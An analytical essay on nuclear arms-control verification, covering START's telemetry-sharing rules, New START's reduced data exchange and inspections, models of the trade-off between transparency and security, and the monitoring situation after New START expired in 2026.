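In START, the two governments stopped trying to separate the data needed for verification from other flight-test data. Under Article X, the country testing an ICBM or submarine-launched missile chose what to measure, but it had to take measurements during every flight test and broadcast all of them.

The article banned encoding or jamming signals. It also banned broadcasting in a narrow beam, which only a few well-placed stations could receive, and recording the data in a recoverable capsule instead of broadcasting it.

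A tester could sometimes encode the readings from a reentry vehicle and did not have to explain them, so it might still have hidden readings about the boosting stages among them. The treaty therefore banned broadcasting any data about the stages or the releasing platform from a reentry vehicle. Neither side could launch missiles with reentry vehicles from its space launch sites either, since it might have used such launches to avoid the rules on sharing data.

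Both sides probably found sharing test data acceptable because both had something to learn. The Soviet Union had built two kinds of mobile ICBM in the 1980s, and the United States was developing a small single-warhead missile during the negotiations. Planners who do not know what a rival's missile can do tend to assume the worst, and the Congressional Research Service thinks that sharing telemetry may have eased such suspicions. Two days before the treaty was signed, each government also promised, as a gesture of goodwill, to stop encoding and jamming telemetry from its tests 120 days after signature. The promise would last a year, or until the treaty took effect if that came sooner.

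Even when a missile broadcast its data in the clear, a listening station could miss part of the flight, so START also required the tester to send the other side tapes of everything broadcast. The tapes were due within 50 days of the flight, which the two sides later extended to 65. The Federation of American Scientists' *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Protocol on Telemetric Information*, the American government's commentary, explains that the tester could send copies and merge recordings from several ground stations as long as nothing was missing. The tester also had to identify any gaps and explain them where possible.

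If the tapes were incomplete or unreadable, the receiving side had 45 days to complain, and the tester then had 30 days to explain or send better copies. Under these original deadlines, a government might have waited about four months after a flight for a usable recording.

The two countries used different equipment, so each also needed machines that could play the other's tapes. The Federation of American Scientists' *Protocol on Telemetric Information* records that each agreed to supply the other with playback machines and install them at a site the recipient chose. The supplier paid for this but did not have to translate the manuals. The United States also sent Russia some related equipment as a gesture of goodwill.

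### Reading the recordings

Even an uncoded recording is a long string of binary digits. The transmitting equipment groups the digits into words and the words into frames, and each reading has its own place in a frame. For example, a missile that sends 50 frames a second, each with 100 ten-digit words, transmits 50,000 digits a second, and three of the 100 words might hold the acceleration readings. An analyst who does not know where a frame begins, or which words to look at, has to work it out by trial and error.

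START therefore required the tester to supply a key to the format. The key gave the number of digits in a word and words in a frame, the pattern that marked the start or end of a frame, the position of each reading, and any method used to compress the data or correct errors. But the tester had to name a reading and supply the conversion into physical units only if analysts needed that reading to work out the acceleration, the moments when stages separated, or the moments when the missile commanded and carried out the release of reentry vehicles. Other readings needed only a label. The other side could see, for example, that channel 47 was rising without being told that it recorded a temperature.

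The commands and the releases were separate items so that, if the missile sent a separation command and no reentry vehicle came off, the other side could see that the test had simulated a release.

The tester also had to calculate an acceleration profile, a record of how the acceleration of each stage and the releasing platform changed during the flight. The State Department's *Protocol on Telemetric Information*, as amended to 2002, requires at least five values a second, each with a precision better than 0.1 metres per second squared. If the measurements were not good enough, the tester had to be as precise as it could. In the unlikely event that it had no relevant measurements, it still had to provide a profile based on its engineers' estimates.

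With this precision, an analyst could see the first release in the earlier example directly, because the acceleration rises by 0.16. With an engine a quarter as strong, the rise would be only 0.04, less than the permitted error in a single value. But the analyst could average the 50 values from the ten seconds before the release and the 50 from the ten seconds after. If the errors were random, this would reduce the error in each average to about 0.014 (0.1 ÷ √50), and the step would be visible again. Errors in the same direction would not average out, but they would shift both averages about equally.

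The profile was more useful as a check because it partly duplicated the tapes. Analysts could calculate their own curve from the recorded readings, compare it with the tester's curve, and compare both with their radar data. To go undetected, a false profile would have had to match both the readings and the radar data.

### Exempted tests and trustworthy tapes

Each side could make exceptions to the broadcasting rules in up to eleven flight tests a year, but only for the missile's front section, chiefly the reentry vehicles. Both sides still had to make public the readings from the boosting stages and the releasing platform on every test, so analysts could always estimate throw-weight and count releases.

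The treaty set further limits on the exceptions:

- A side could use no more than four of the eleven on any type of missile that had flown with a platform for releasing warheads.
- A test in which the tester both recorded data in a capsule and encoded it counted as two. Two such tests of one type would therefore have used up the type's whole allowance.
- The tester could use capsules only for readings from reentry vehicles during the plasma phase, the part of the return flight when radio does not work. The Minuteman II was an exception, because its reentry vehicles already recorded data in this way throughout the flight and redesigning them would have been expensive.
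- Encoding was allowed only on retired and former types of missile and on at most two tests a year of one existing type. A side had to name this type 30 days before the first encoded test and could not switch to another until it retired the missile.

The last of these limits meant that a newly developed missile could never fly with coded telemetry. Encoding also could not begin until the front section had separated from the platform, or from the last stage if there was no platform.

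The treaty allowed capsules because a reentry vehicle cannot transmit data during part of its descent. It meets the atmosphere at several kilometres a second, and friction surrounds it with a layer of charged particles, or plasma, that blocks radio signals. To learn what happens during those seconds, engineers have to record the data on board and either recover the recording or transmit it afterwards. The other side could not intercept the original readings, so it had to rely on the tester for an honest copy.

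The protocol dealt with this by requiring the reentry vehicle, where possible, to broadcast everything it measured before and after the plasma blackout. The later broadcast also had to include some of the readings stored during the blackout. The other side could record these signals and compare them with the tape that arrived weeks later. A laboratory that altered the tape would have had to leave the broadcast readings unchanged and make its false ones join smoothly with them at both ends.

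This check was incomplete. The tester chose which stored readings to repeat and did not have to fit a transmitter for this purpose. A reentry vehicle that hit the ground while still surrounded by plasma could not send anything afterwards, and the tester did not have to hand over a tape from a capsule it failed to recover. These gaps mattered little for the treaty, because by then the platform had released all its reentry vehicles and the readings needed to estimate throw-weight had already been transmitted uncoded. Forging the last few seconds of data would have hidden information about warhead performance, which START did not limit.

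The uncoded broadcast protected against false tapes in the same way for the rest of the flight. The tester could not know exactly which parts the other side had recorded, so changing any part would have been risky.

### The smaller exchange under New START

During the New START negotiations, Russia strongly resisted sharing telemetry. It argued that the exchange had become one-sided, because Russia was testing new missiles while the United States only occasionally tested old ones. The objection was reasonable. The United States would have learned a good deal from a tape of a new Russian missile, but after fifteen years of START, Russia would have learned little new from another tape of a Minuteman III.

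According to press reports cited by the Congressional Research Service, the two sides began to settle the matter in January 2010, when President Barack Obama's national security adviser and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff went to Moscow. The United States gave up a general ban on encoding, and Russia agreed to exchange data from a few tests. The protocol required both sides to share telemetry from the same number of launches, up to five a year. The contents of the American commentary published by FAS show that the two sides kept many of START's practical arrangements, including interpretive data, playback equipment, spare parts and training.

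The number could be much lower than five. The Daily Signal, a conservative news site, reported that the two sides agreed to exchange data from one launch each for 2011. It expected Russia to choose tests of ageing missiles rather than new ones, and objected that Russia could encode telemetry from any test it did not plan to share. The United States might then receive data on a missile it already understood and be unable to read the signals from the one it wanted to know about.

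The critics were right about how the rule could work, although the Daily Signal was only predicting Russia's choice. The tester's freedom to choose probably also helped win Russian consent, since it addressed Moscow's complaint about giving away more than it got. Without that freedom, an equal number of launches would still have produced an unequal exchange.

Defenders of New START replied that it needed less data. Defense Secretary Robert Gates said the United States did not need telemetry to verify the treaty. New START had no throw-weight limit, and it did not assign a missile a warhead number based on its flight tests. Instead, each side declared how many warheads its deployed missiles actually carried, and inspectors checked a sample. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation had argued similarly during the talks that changes to the limits should determine which checks were necessary.

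This argument is convincing as far as verification goes. A flight test in which a missile releases six reentry vehicles would not contradict a declaration that missiles of the same type carry one each in their silos, because New START allowed both. More telemetry would not have improved the check on declared warheads, since a test shows only what the test missile carried.

In *Verification After the New START Treaty*, Smith (2020), who had drafted a critical report on the treaty while on the Senate Intelligence Committee's staff, objects to the limits themselves. He argues that a government could legally test a missile with many warheads, deploy it with one, and add the others quickly in a crisis. He cites an estimate that Russia could have added about a third more warheads to its missiles this way, and the United States even more. Telemetry would show how many warheads each type of missile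 could carry, which would help a government judge how quickly its rival could add them.

Smith wants a future treaty to restore the ban on encoding telemetry and the full exchange of telemetry, together with START's practice of counting warheads by what a missile has shown it can carry. Telemetry would be useful intelligence on its own, but it would not verify any limit without the counting rule. If telemetry were not shared, the rule would depend on whatever signals each side could intercept. The proposals would reduce each side's freedom to vary the number of warheads on each missile, a freedom the United States had wanted in New START.

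American officials wanted some telemetry even though they did not need it for verification. Intelligence agencies had found the START data useful, and Ellen Tauscher, the under secretary of state for arms control, described including telemetry in the new treaty as part of building confidence. Unnamed sources told reporters that newer tracking technology, most of it classified, could provide the same information without Russian help. Outsiders cannot check that claim, but if it is true, the exchange mattered more as a sign of good relations than as a source of data.

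The obligation to share telemetry ended when New START expired in February 2026, three years after Russia suspended the treaty. The United States and Russia can still try to record each other's missile tests, but no treaty requires either country to leave its signals uncoded.

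## How did the treaties limit what cooperation gave away?

Flight-test data that show how much weight a missile can deliver also help an enemy prepare for it. A list of bases can serve as a list of targets, and a photograph of nine launchers beside their garages shows an attacker where to aim. SIPRI's *The technology of verification* points out that governments check treaties with the same instruments they use for spying. Each side therefore had to show enough to convince its rival that it was complying, without helping the rival do better in a war.

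### The trade-off as a bargaining problem

*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2019) models this dilemma mathematically. In the model, one state, here called the host, can secretly build weapons, and another, the monitor, tries to detect it. In each round, the monitor either offers to settle their dispute or takes costly action, such as attacking or building weapons of its own. The host decides whether to allow monitoring, whether to accept the offer, and whether to spend money on arming, which only sometimes succeeds.

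Openness makes the monitor more likely to detect arming by the host, but it may also improve the monitor's prospects in a war or arms race. An agreement therefore has to make detection likely enough to deter the host from cheating (the transparency requirement) without helping the monitor so much that it would rather attack than keep the agreement (the security requirement).

An example with invented numbers shows how the two requirements can conflict. Suppose an agreement would save the two states a combined 10 units by preventing an arms race. Arming costs the host 1 unit a round and has a one in ten chance of success, which is worth 50 units, so a round of cheating is worth 0.1 × 50 − 1 = 4 units. The host can lose at most the 10 units saved, either because the monitor detects the arming or because the arming succeeds and becomes obvious. If the chance of detection is p, the expected loss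 is (0.1 + 0.9p) × 10, which reaches 4 when p is one third. If satellites alone can detect arming a third of the time, the two states can reach an agreement without cooperative monitoring.

If satellites detect arming only 10 per cent of the time, the host has to open up. It could later shut the monitors out and arm openly, which is also worth 4 units, so the agreement must leave it at least that much. That leaves 6 units for the monitor, which will prefer to attack if openness has improved its prospects by more than that.

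Suppose each extra ten percentage points of detection is worth 1 unit to the monitor in a fight, at the host's expense. The monitor's gain then stays within 6 units until detection reaches 70 per cent, which is the security limit. Deterring the host from arming requires a detection rate of about 36 per cent, slightly more than a third because openness has weakened the host and given it more reason to arm. An agreement can therefore work at any level between 36 and 70 per cent. If each ten points is worth 3 units instead, the security limit falls to 30 per cent while deterrence requires 45, and no agreement is possible.

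In Coe and Vaynman's model, if openness gave the monitor no military advantage, some level of openness would always support an agreement, however tempting it was to cheat. They therefore think arms control is rare mainly because monitors also learn things that give them a military advantage. However, the model assumes that both states would accept any agreement that left them better off. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* argues that the two sides must first be open to a deal in principle, and expresses doubt that they are now.

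### How well the evidence fits

Coe and Vaynman's clearest case is Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq had suspended its banned weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors. The Special Security Office, which was responsible for concealing the programmes, also guarded Saddam Hussein, and the United States was trying to have him overthrown. The CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams, so Saddam had good reason to fear that inspections of his palaces would help his enemies. American officials mostly took his resistance as a sign that he was hiding weapons.

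Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships but not armies or air forces. Spies and newspapers could follow the building of a battleship, but checking aircraft and troops would have required inspectors. The British government feared that inspectors would discover how small its military stocks were, which one minister called the "bareness of the cupboard". It worried about its friends as well as its enemies, because France might then have stopped relying on Britain's promise of protection.

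Coe and Vaynman's Cold War comparison is weaker. They credit the arrival of spy satellites for the success of SALT I after the 1964 proposal to freeze missile and bomber numbers had failed. But American satellites were photographing the Soviet Union before 1964. Coe and Vaynman also acknowledge that the freeze would have left Moscow behind in numbers. By 1972, Moscow had more launchers than Washington. Better satellites probably helped, but they were not the only change.

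The arms races in the three cases account for about 40 per cent of the world's military spending over two centuries. This makes the cases important, but it does not show how much of that spending the trade-off caused.

### What each side feared

In 1951 the CIA estimated that more thorough inspections would make Soviet concealment harder but increase the risk of "sensitive disclosures by the US" (quoted in the online appendix to Coe and Vaynman's article). It expected Moscow to gain heavily from inspections of atomic research, about which the Soviets had little intelligence, and the United States to gain more general information, because Soviet society was so closed.

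Soviet officials feared that inspectors would find targets. A 1963 paper for the American arms control agency judged this to be their main concern, since access to Soviet territory could help the United States plan an attack on Soviet forces. It also said that Soviet leaders objected to having an outside authority on their soil.

By the time of the INF talks in the 1980s, the two sides had partly swapped positions on inspections. The United States had proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere", but as agreement came closer, its officials worried that Soviet inspectors would see stealth technology, radar and industrial processes. Some called the plan the "Fruit Loops" proposal because it would have let Soviet inspectors into a breakfast cereal factory. The CIA recommended dropping on-site inspections.

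Soviet political leaders were beginning to suspect that the armed forces were hiding incompetence rather than valuable secrets. At a Politburo meeting in August 1986, the chief of the General Staff, Sergei Akhromeev, objected that inspectors in Europe would see how weak and disorganised Soviet divisions were. The political members outvoted him. The following year the Soviet negotiator offered to let inspectors inside missile factories, when the United States was asking only to post them at the gates.

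These changes make it hard to believe the earlier positions were sincere. Coe and Vaynman write that the United States sometimes proposed inspections it would have considered unsafe for itself, expecting Moscow to refuse and look bad.

### An X-ray of one part of a missile

The INF negotiators arranged for missiles leaving the factory at Votkinsk to be checked without revealing most of the missiles' secrets. The banned SS-20 and the permitted SS-25 had the same first stage but different second stages. American monitors could tell them apart by measuring the second stage with a scanner through the closed canister, so they did not need to open it and see the rest of the SS-25.

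The Soviet Union could accept the scanner only if it could check how much the scanner recorded. Soviet officials watched closely how the Americans used it, and later complained that it had recorded images several centimetres larger than the treaty allowed.

### The clauses that protected secrets

START's negotiators used several ways to limit what each side gave away. The US State Department text let both governments publish most of the first data exchange, but not geographic coordinates or site diagrams. The US State Department's *Releasability of Information Contained in Notifications*, a set of rules from May 1994, sorted the later notices into three groups:

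- Governments could not publish display requests, missile serial numbers or notices of flight tests. They also had to remove coordinates from any notice they published.
- They could publish regular data updates and most notices about scrapping weapons after three months.
- They could publish notices about moving mobile launchers after three months, unless the government that had sent the notice objected.

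The ban on publishing display requests may explain why no public count of displays exists. The US State Department's *Releasability of Telemetric Information* sets out a similar rule for flight-test tapes, under which a country could publish its own tapes but not the other side's.

These rules did not solve the problem Coe and Vaynman describe, because the rival already had the information. They probably protected the two countries mainly from third parties, such as other nuclear powers. They also made it harder for outside researchers to check either government's claims about compliance.

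Other clauses limited what a rival could learn. START banned concealment that impeded verification, including at test ranges, where analysts needed to see which missile went with which launcher. But it exempted camouflage at ICBM bases and in the deployment areas around them, and shelters that protected weapons from the weather. A crew could therefore hide its launcher under netting in a forest, and had to show it only if it was in a compound that the other side had named for a display.

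Testers could also protect secrets by choosing what to measure in flight. According to the American government's commentary, published by the Federation of American Scientists, they did not have to make any particular measurement on board, so engineers could leave out a sensor whose readings would be sensitive.

The limited permission to encrypt data from the front section after separation mostly protected information about how the warhead performed. Under the State Department text, a tester that used this permission could also leave the encrypted tracks and their recording format out of the summary that came with the tape.

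The negotiators also accepted that monitors could not check every rule. START banned launchers that could fire more than one type of missile without conversion, but according to the Federation of American Scientists it had no procedure for testing whether a launcher could do so. Silos and submarine tubes were largely exempt from inspection, and space launch sites were entirely exempt.

A government could suspend notices, inspections and displays during an operational dispersal, which protected its launchers when their locations would have been most useful to an attacker. It still had to announce the dispersal, so the other side knew at once that it would receive less information. Within three days of the announced end, the government had to resume notices and provide updated data in every category. The right to inspections and displays returned after four days. Analysts could then rebuild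 their count, but they could not recover the information they had missed during the dispersal.

### Why a display costs less than a visit

The host of a display had 12 hours to prepare and could put away papers, tools and anything else that the treaty did not require it to show. Satellite photographs could then show the launchers, but not gauge readings, conversations or whether the guards had been paid.

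An inspector might do all of these things and also recruit an informant. START tried to reduce this risk by requiring each side to submit its inspectors' names, birthplaces and passport numbers. The US State Department's *Inspection Protocol* let the other side object to anyone on the list. A display needed no such list because nobody from the other side attended.

Displays still revealed where some launchers were for at least six hours, but START limited the danger by capping each request at a tenth of a side's road-mobile launchers. If a country had 288 and displayed 27, an attacker using the photographs as a target list would still have had to find the other 261. After the display, crews could close the roofs or drive the launchers away, and the photographs would soon be out of date.

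The side requesting a display probably revealed information too. Its choice of base suggested which sites it suspected, and its choice of hour might have hinted at when its satellites passed over.

A display therefore gave away fewer secrets than an inspection, but it could not reveal how many warheads a missile carried or what was inside a canister. Monitors needed inspectors to learn those things, and the host had to accept the extra exposure.

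### When sensors improve

Coe and Vaynman expected better sensors to make arms control easier, because a state that can see enough with its own sensors does not need the other side to open up. In the invented example, satellites that detected arming 35 per cent of the time would make cooperation unnecessary. In *Better Monitoring and Better Spying*, however, Vaynman (2021) argues that technologies such as small satellites and artificial intelligence can improve monitoring without making agreements easier, because states also have to consider the harm the information could do them.

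A satellite network that could follow every mobile missile launcher on patrol would give an excellent count, but an attacker could also use it to locate them all. A country might respond by hiding its launchers better, or by refusing displays that gave the network a starting point for tracking them.

A display also gives away more as cameras improve, even if the treaty does not change. A crew that opened its garage roofs in 1995 could assume satellite photographs would show the shape of a launcher. A sharper camera might also record equipment on the vehicle or signs of poor maintenance. Old photographs remain on file, and new software may find details in them that nobody noticed before.

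Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, writes that Vaynman's underlying concern is whether a state can demonstrate control over the information it collects. Daley fears a cycle in AI agreements in which a host worried about what monitors can infer supplies less data, and the monitors, now less certain, demand more access. The cycle is plausible, but START suggests that negotiators can interrupt it by agreeing in advance what each side will show and for how long.

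### Were launchers an easy case?

Some of START's success may have come from the kind of weapons it covered. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) examines how technology with both civilian and military uses affects cooperation. As Daley summarises it, ICBM silos are large, fixed and easy to distinguish, whereas a fermenter may produce beer, vaccines or biological weapons.

The argument that launchers were easy is convincing for silos. Declaring their coordinates gave away little, because each side already knew where the other's silos were and a silo relies on concrete rather than secrecy for protection.

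The argument fails for mobile missiles, which survive mainly because an attacker does not know where they are. The United States could verify the 1972 limits on silos without Soviet help but judged that verifying a ban on mobile INF missiles required inspectors. Coe and Vaynman quote the director of the American arms control agency, who explained in 1987 that mobile launchers could move frequently and at night.

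START could still limit mobile missiles because monitors needed to know how many launchers there were, and the owner could reveal that number while keeping their locations secret. Displays let analysts count launchers at their home base while others stayed hidden on patrol. Submarines on patrol depend even more on secrecy, but analysts can count their missile tubes in the shipyard.

The hardest cases arose when the evidence of compliance was secret, as in the dispute over the electronics of the converted B-52s. An open display would not have helped, because even a sharp photograph of the aircraft does not show its wiring.

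## How much confidence did these measures add?

Each government gave up some secrecy by opening garages and handing over tapes, so that its rival could be surer it was keeping the treaty. In the 1980s, American governments changed their view of how sure the United States needed to be.

### Adequate and effective verification

During the SALT talks, American officials called a treaty adequately verifiable if they had high confidence of detecting any militarily significant violation in time to offset it. Reagan's officials thought this standard was too lax. According to the Congressional Research Service, they believed Moscow might break treaty rules even when it gained no military advantage, and that the United States would suffer politically if the Soviet Union seemed able to cheat at will. They wanted "effective" verification, which would also detect smaller violations that might call for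 a political response.

If the Soviet Union had kept ten more launchers than the 2,250 that SALT II would have allowed from 1981, monitoring that missed them could still have been adequate, because ten launchers would hardly have affected the outcome of a war. It would not have been effective, because a president who knew about them might have wanted to protest. Monitors need much more help, such as a list of locations or a right to visit, to find ten extra launchers than to find several hundred.

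In practice the two standards were close. An official from the 1970s could have given the same testimony that Paul Nitze, one of Reagan's arms control advisers, gave in support of the INF Treaty in 1988. Nitze claimed high but not perfect confidence that Moscow could not keep a "militarily meaningful" force in the field without the United States getting some indication of it.

The choice of standard is political because satellite images cannot settle how much undetected cheating is tolerable. It depends partly on the rival's apparent intentions. In the 1970s and 1980s many Americans assumed that Moscow was looking for ways to cheat, and negotiators designed the INF and START checks around elaborate scenarios of how it might do so. The choice also depends on whether a government would act on the violations it found. Many critics of the early treaties thought Washington would detect Soviet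 violations and do nothing, so better monitoring could not have won them over.

### The SALT years

In February 1978 the State Department sent senators a summary of alleged Soviet violations of SALT I. The department conceded that some cheating might go undetected, but expected to discover, in time to respond, any violation big enough to alter the nuclear balance. A Heritage Foundation study from the same year reviews the cases and is sceptical of that claim.

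The most alarming case began in 1973, when American intelligence found about 150 new silos of an unfamiliar design in Soviet missile fields, a year after the freeze on new launchers. Moscow said they were launch control centres, although they had some features of missile silos, such as doors that could be blown away. The two sides discussed them in 1975 and 1976. In early 1977 the United States closed the matter after concluding that the silos were being used as control centres. Satellites had found the silos quickly, but American officials needed a Soviet explanation and several more years of watching to decide what they were for.

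In another case, the Soviet Union had to dismantle old launchers as it put new missile submarines to sea. By 1976 it was due to have dismantled 51, and before the Americans raised the subject, it told the Standing Consultative Commission that 41 were late. It then agreed to hold back further submarines from sea trials until the work was done, and did so. Soviet officials presumably expected American satellites to notice the delay, so they would have lost little by admitting it early.

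The third dispute was over the SS-19, a missile of about 100 cubic metres that replaced one of 69. The United States had stated in 1972 that it would treat any missile much larger than the existing light ones as heavy, but Moscow had never agreed. The agreed rule covered only silo dimensions, which could grow by 10 to 15 per cent, and American intelligence did not detect any larger increase. A silo that grew by 15 per cent in both depth and diameter would have 52 per cent more volume (1.15³ = 1.52). Satellites had verified the rule well enough, but displays and declarations would not have helped because the rule did not limit missile size, which was Washington's concern.

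The charges under SALT II were harder to settle. Reagan's complaints about coded telemetry, excess launchers and the SS-25 rested on intercepted signals, satellite counts and estimates of throw-weight. His administration also suspected that the Soviet Union had secretly deployed the SS-16, a mobile ICBM that SALT II banned. According to the Heritage Foundation's *New START* (2010), American satellites and other sensors could not provide enough evidence for a "definitive conclusion". The SS-16 shared its first two stages with the SS-20, which was legal, and this probably made the evidence harder to interpret.

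The 1979 data base listed no Soviet mobile ICBM launchers, so one confirmed SS-16 launcher would have proved it wrong. But the treaty gave the United States no right to have a suspicious launcher brought into the open or to inspect it, so doubt remained about whether the Soviet Union had any.

Mayhew and colleagues argue that governments' positions in compliance disputes become fixed once the disputes are public, and recommend settling them early and confidentially. Their example is the INF Treaty, but the SALT cases also fit, since the two sides settled the silo question in private and never settled Reagan's public charges. But relations were much worse by the 1980s, which probably explains both why the charges were made public and why they were never settled.

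### START's compliance record

Under START the United States had the full set of checks, and it still found violations. The Heritage Foundation's 2010 study quotes three from a State Department compliance report of 2005:

- Russia had stopped inspectors from measuring the canisters of SS-24 missiles inside their railcars.
- It had kept SS-25 launchers outside their declared restricted areas for long periods.
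- It had sometimes used covers that were too large when inspectors came to count reentry vehicles.

START let the host cover its reentry vehicles to protect their design, provided inspectors could still tell there were no more than the declared number. An oversized cover might hide an extra vehicle.

None of these findings showed that Russia had more missiles or warheads than START allowed. Two could have come only from inspectors, because they concerned what inspectors were allowed to do and see. Satellites could photograph an SS-25 launcher outside its compound, but parking it there broke a rule only because Russia had declared the compound and agreed to base its launchers inside. A treaty with more requirements can be violated in more ways, so START's longer list of small violations does not mean that Russia behaved worse than the Soviet Union had under SALT.

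Either side could take such complaints to the treaty's Joint Compliance and Inspection Commission. Russia eventually let inspectors enter the site where it was keeping the SS-25s and check the warheads there. The Heritage Foundation concludes, more pessimistically, that Russia had shown it could operate mobile missiles for a long time from sites unlike its normal bases. That is a fair warning about a hidden force, but the United States knew where these launchers were.

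The Congressional Research Service thinks START was especially valuable because for 15 years the two governments had to talk to each other about their most sensitive weapons. This benefit is hard to measure, but it was partly practical, since several New START negotiators had worked as START inspectors.

### The argument over New START

When the Senate debated New START in 2010, American intelligence agencies prepared a secret estimate of how well they could monitor the treaty. Smith, a critic of the treaty, writes that the agencies' main concern was probably "breakout", a quick expansion beyond the treaty's limits. The agencies thought Russia was less likely to cheat on the number of deployed warheads, since it could legally keep spare warheads ready to load. Outsiders cannot check his account against the estimate.

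Smith also argues that the United States could not verify the limit of 1,550 warheads. Inspectors could check the warheads on only ten missiles a year, which he puts at 2 to 3 per cent of the force. Finding more warheads on one missile than Russia had declared would not prove that the total was above 1,550, nor would finding that all ten matched prove that it was below.

A sample cannot prove either point, but it can make large-scale cheating risky. Suppose Russia had 400 deployed missiles and secretly added two warheads to each of 75, putting it 150 over the limit. If inspectors chose ten missiles at random, they would have about an 87 per cent chance of picking at least one of the 75 (1 − 0.8125¹⁰). If Russia had added one warhead to each of only ten missiles, the chance would fall to about 22 per cent.

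Both figures assume that Russia left the extra warheads in place when it learned that inspectors were coming. The Heritage Foundation objected that New START gave the host 24 hours to prepare a site, compared with nine under START. A crew might use that time to remove extra warheads from one or two missiles, but doing so for dozens would be much harder.

Declarations also made the sample more useful. Twice a year each side stated how many warheads were on the missiles at each base. When inspectors arrived, the host also had to state how many were on each missile. If the twice-yearly figure for a base with 30 missiles was 90, the figures for the individual missiles had to add up to about 90, allowing for recent changes. A side hiding 20 warheads there would have had to lie about particular missiles, and the inspectors then chose which one to look at. The Heritage Foundation is therefore only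 half right that data exchanges "do not verify anything".

Smith's argument about factory monitoring was stronger. The Pentagon told Congress in 1991 that monitoring the gates at Votkinsk and Magna cost $12.4 million a year, which is very little for an exact count of new mobile missiles.

The Senate approved the treaty by 71 votes to 26 and required the president to certify every year that American satellites and other technical means could give timely warning if Russia prepared to break out of it. The Obama and Trump administrations both certified this, which Smith suggests would surprise anyone who had read the 2010 estimate. He still wrote in 2020 that Russia appeared to have complied, but added that nobody finds what has been successfully hidden.

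### When inspections and data stopped

According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *The End of New START*, the United States and Russia agreed to halt the treaty's inspections during the COVID-19 pandemic, and Russia refused to restart them in 2022. That November Russia called off a meeting of the treaty's compliance commission, and in January 2023 the State Department told Congress that it could not certify Russian compliance, as the Arms Control Association reported.

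Russia suspended the treaty in February 2023 and stopped its data updates and notices, although it promised to stay within the limits. The United States withheld its own data update that March and most notices from June. From then on, American officials judged Russian forces mainly with satellites and other national technical means.

The U.S. State Department's *Report to Congress on Implementation of the New START Treaty* (2025) covers 2024, the second year of Russia's suspension of the treaty. The department had "high confidence" that Russia had not engaged in large-scale activity above the treaty's limits that year, but could not determine whether it had stayed within the limit of 1,550 deployed warheads. Russia was probably close to that number for much of the year and might have exceeded it by a few warheads for part of it. The department called this a serious compliance concern but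 did not think it threatened American security.

A single submarine could make that much difference. Russia declared 1,474 deployed warheads in March 2022, 76 below the treaty limit, according to the Arms Control Association's *Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces Under New START*. A submarine with 16 missiles carrying six warheads each accounts for 96. If one returned to service after a long overhaul, Russia would have had to remove warheads elsewhere to stay within the limit. Satellites could show the submarine leaving the yard, but not how many warheads its missiles carried. The treaty required Russia to report that the missiles were deployed again, and its next data update would have shown the new total.

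The department said the missing declarations had given analysts a baseline, and the missing inspections had let them confirm the number of warheads on individual missiles. It said the risk of being caught had also discouraged false declarations. Data and inspections would not have removed all uncertainty about the exact number in 2024, it added, but they would have been "uniquely valuable".

Satellite monitoring was still adequate in 2024 by the standards of the 1970s, but not by the Reagan administration's standard, because it could not confirm or rule out a small excess. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* notes that the suspicion of an excess came from national technical means. That is an impressive result for remote monitoring, although the government's evidence is in a classified annex.

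Critics thought Washington was too relaxed about Russian compliance. The National Institute for Public Policy (2025), a Virginia think tank, called it "wholly misleading" for an American arms control official to say there was no evidence of Russian noncompliance if the United States could not monitor compliance. The objection is fair for warheads but goes too far for missiles, launchers and bombers, which satellites could still count reasonably well.

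### After the treaty expired

New START expired on 5 February 2026, and the United States had not formally answered President Vladimir Putin's offer to keep to the treaty's limits for another year. Just before the expiry, Russia's foreign ministry said that neither side was bound any longer (CBS News, *Last arms control treaty limiting U.S., Russian nuclear weapons expires*). A week later, the foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, told parliament that Russia would stay within the limits only as long as the United States did (Liang 2026, *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty*).

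Neither government now has to declare its strategic forces to the other. New START's ban on interfering with the other side's satellites has also lapsed. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-Russian Nuclear Arms Control* (2026) mentions proposals to replace some of these obligations with political commitments, such as voluntary data exchanges or a promise not to interfere with monitoring satellites, but says it is uncertain whether Russia would discuss them.

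Outsiders have also lost information. The treaty's end also ended the annual public report on its implementation and the Senate's requirement that satellites be certified each year as good enough for monitoring. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New START Has Expired. Congress’s Oversight Tools Shouldn’t* urges Congress to require new reports.

The possible increases in deployed warheads are now much larger than the few warheads that worried the State Department in 2024. The Federation of American Scientists estimates that Russia could add about 400 warheads to its ICBMs and another 200 to 300 to its submarines. The United States could double the 400 on its ICBMs and realistically add 400 to 500 to its submarines. Each submarine has to return to port for loading, which would take many months in all, so satellites might give some warning.

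By late September 2026, talks on a replacement had not begun. The Kremlin's spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, said they should have started "yesterday" (DeCamp, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'*, 2026). On 19 November, Trump, Putin and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, met in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. Their statement contained no steps towards limits (Arms Control Association, *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction*, 2026) and set no timetable (The Korea Times, *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*, 2026).

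### What cooperation contributed

The analysts who assessed 2024 for the 2025 report had detailed Russian declarations up to early 2023 and records from hundreds of earlier inspections, so they already knew which bases to watch and roughly how many warheads each type of missile carried. The State Department had warned, in a passage quoted by Defence Blog's *U.S. State Dept says Russia has failed to create strategic imbalance*, that its confidence would "diminish over time" if Russia kept withholding the checks. The two years after the suspension are therefore better evidence of how long old declarations stay useful than of what satellites can do without any.

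The 1980s are a better guide to what satellites could do with little cooperation, and the unresolved SS-16 charge suggests that they were poor at identifying mobile missiles. Satellites are much better now, so the comparison is not exact. Cooperation probably added least for silos and submarines, which were easy to see, and most for mobile missiles and warheads. Much of the extra confidence about warheads came from inspectors, and none of the published findings above came from a display. A display that revealed nothing may still have reassured the side that asked for it, but no government has published an estimate of how much.

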